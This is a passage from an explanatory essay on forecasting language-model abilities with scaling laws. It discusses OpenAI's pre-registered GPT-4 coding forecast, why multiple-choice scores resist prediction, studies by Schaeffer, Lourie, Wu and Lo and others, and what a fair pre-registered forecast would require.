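OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast over a much wider range of compute. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company registered predictions of the model's results on HumanEval, using only information available before training began. It based the predictions on smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

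OpenAI sorted the problems by how well the smaller models did on them, left out the 15 hardest and divided the rest into six groups. For each group it fitted

−average of log(pass rate) = a · C^(−k)

where C is training compute and a and k are positive constants. The pass rate of a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI describes the prediction for the third-easiest group as very accurate and those for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The report shows the accurate prediction in a graph but gives no figure for the error.

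The predicted quantity also differs from the share of problems solved, because it is an average of log pass rates. A model with a pass rate of 50 per cent on every problem has an average log pass rate of −0.69. Another model that always solves half of the problems, and solves each of the others in a quarter of its attempts, has the same average but an overall pass rate of 62.5 per cent. An accurate forecast of the average can therefore leave some doubt about the overall pass rate, which is the score most people would want to know.

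OpenAI's method needs problems that every model in the fit has solved at least once in a large number of attempts, so OpenAI left out the hardest ones. OpenAI predicted how an existing ability would improve, while Snell and colleagues tried to predict when a missing one would appear. Because these tasks are so different, the much shorter range of Snell and colleagues' predictions does not mean that their method is worse.

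OpenAI also gave an example where simple extrapolation would have failed. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The company wrote that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

The coding forecast is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, because OpenAI made the forecast before it knew the outcome. But outsiders learned of the forecast and the result at the same time, so they have to trust the company's account of when it made the forecast and its choice of what to publish.

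### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

The coding forecast used the chance of producing a working answer. In a multiple-choice test, the result also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong answers. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues studied this effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they used several measures of correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. These measures equal 1 when the two rise perfectly together and are near 0 when there is no trend.

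"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" measured how closely models' scores on individual questions correlated with training compute. It first used the log-probability that a model gives to the correct option out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90 per cent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. That share fell to about 40 per cent when the probabilities were rescaled to count only the available options. Scoring by accuracy weakened the relationship further.

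Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.40. It answers correctly if the three other options have 0.20 each, but incorrectly if one of them has 0.45 and the other two share the remaining 0.15. A forecaster who predicted the 0.40 perfectly would therefore still not know whether the model will answer correctly.

This uncertainty does not necessarily average out over many questions. When a larger model moves probability from one wrong option to another, the effect on its score depends on whether either was competing with the correct one. As with LaMDA, larger models tended to raise the probability of the wrong options as well as the right one, but by very uneven amounts. At any given probability for the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

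The Brier score had smoothed out some jumps in the 2023 study, but it hardly made performance easier to predict, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the incorrect answer options.

The correlations do not measure forecasting error directly. Scores on a question that every model answers correctly have no correlation with compute, yet the next model's score is easy to predict. The study is therefore better evidence about why forecasts go wrong than about how often they do. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but they leave open whether this would work.

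Wu and Lo (2024), whose work Berti and colleagues also describe, found another way an average can mislead. They sorted multiple-choice questions by difficulty. As models grew, their scores on hard questions fell and then rose. On easy questions, scores rose, fell for a while and then rose again. The two trends could cancel out and leave the overall score flat until both turned upwards.

Their forecasting method fits separate curves to the easy and hard questions, then combines them. It predicted the later rise better than a single S-shaped curve did. But it sorts the questions using results from existing models, and Berti and colleagues doubt it would work as well on a new task.

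### How well small experiments predict large models

Forecasts are more reliable when they cover many tasks at once. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a law that relates a model's loss to its average performance across tasks, but left the prediction of individual tasks to later work.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined each of the 46 tasks in that study separately. Only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

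The 39 per cent figure depends partly on how the tests were set up. Lourie and colleagues compared results for ten of the tasks with those from a second study, and some of the patterns changed. CommonsenseQA had an irregular curve in the first study, which used fewer answer choices, and a clean one in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it. A task whose scores follow a trend can therefore look unpredictable when researchers have too few suitable models.

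The text used to measure the loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a reading task called CoQA. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when the loss was measured on C4, but the order seemed to reverse when it was measured on computer code. Anyone forecasting from loss should therefore also choose this text in advance.

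Even models with almost the same loss on the same text can differ in ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who trained two copies of a Llama 2 model further on a new language. One copy received only that language, and the other also received some English. Their losses in the new language were almost identical, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. The copy trained without English had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. This is a further reason to apply a loss threshold, like the one Du and colleagues found, only to models with the same training data.

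Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the first link in the chain, from a model's size to its loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they argue that earlier researchers often found small models unreliable because they had not tuned them well enough. Tuning means trying different hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of the steps in which the parameters change.

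The team fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are hard to tune because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries would find a good setting about 28 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 73 per cent for the larger one. A researcher who tried only four would often underestimate the small model and get the wrong slope for the scaling law.

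The study found that small errors add up when researchers extrapolate the loss, even with good tuning. It assumes that models with the same loss and the same training data have the same abilities, and it accepts that nobody may know in advance what those abilities are.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far ahead success rates can be forecast. It hid the result of the model trained with the most compute, fitted a law to models trained with less, and compared the forecast with the hidden result, a method called backtesting. On the benchmark studied, forecasts were useful when the models used for fitting had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. When they all had less, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

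The study measures error on the negative logarithm of the success rate, which makes errors look smaller when success is rare. If the true rate is 50 per cent, overestimating the negative logarithm by 10 per cent gives a forecast of 47 per cent. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the same 10 per cent overestimate gives a forecast of 0.6 per cent, which is too low by more than a third.

A hundredfold range is shorter than the thousandfold range of OpenAI's coding forecast, though the two are hard to compare because OpenAI used its own models and selected the problems. Both are much longer than the twofold to fourfold range of Snell and colleagues, who started from models that performed at chance. These results suggest that researchers can often predict how an ability will improve once it is measurable, but can predict its first appearance only a short way ahead.

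In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues that predicting when a network will acquire an ability is practically impossible, because so many parts contribute to it. He compares neural networks to the weather and cites an experiment in which changing one starting parameter by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as starting again with new random values.

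This sensitivity is real and helps explain why different seeds can give different results, but it does not show that prediction is impossible. The loss comes from the same sensitive process, yet OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The argument from sensitivity is more convincing for the exact moment when one run acquires one ability than for the average result across many runs or tasks.

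### What a fair test would require

Most of the studies above tested their methods on models whose results were already known. Such backtesting is a sensible way to develop a method, but it lets researchers try several formulas, measures and sets of models and publish the combination that works best, even if they don't intend to mislead anyone. Registering a forecast in advance prevents them from choosing the combination after seeing the results.

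A forecast of a model's ability should fix the questions, the prompt, the number of attempts, any tools and the scoring rule. It should also specify the model's training compute and data, and whether the test comes before or after further training such as reinforcement learning. For example, a developer might predict that its next model will solve between 20 and 35 per cent of 500 unpublished problems, by exact match, on the first attempt, with five examples in the prompt and no tools. If the model solves 50 per cent, the forecast has failed, even if it is easy to draw a smooth curve through all the results afterwards.

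The error range needs a stated probability, because a range from 0 to 100 per cent would always be right. If a forecaster gives 20 independent ranges with 90 per cent confidence, about 18 should contain the result. If that confidence is justified, fewer than 15 will contain it in only about one such set of 20 in every 90. The forecasts should also beat a simple rule, such as assuming that the next model will improve by as much as the last one did.

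The choice of tasks in a forecast matters as much as its accuracy. To test the claim about emergent abilities, forecasters would have to include tasks on which every existing model performs at chance, chosen before anyone knows which ones the next model will learn. Some of these tasks should remain at chance, because otherwise a method that always predicts a breakthrough would look accurate. OpenAI fixed its coding predictions in advance but left out the hardest problems. Snell and colleagues studied the right kind of task, but they already knew most of the results.

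In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. If a company deposited its forecasts with an outside body before training, others could check when they were made without the company revealing its plans. The deposit should include every forecast, so that the company could not later publish only the accurate ones.
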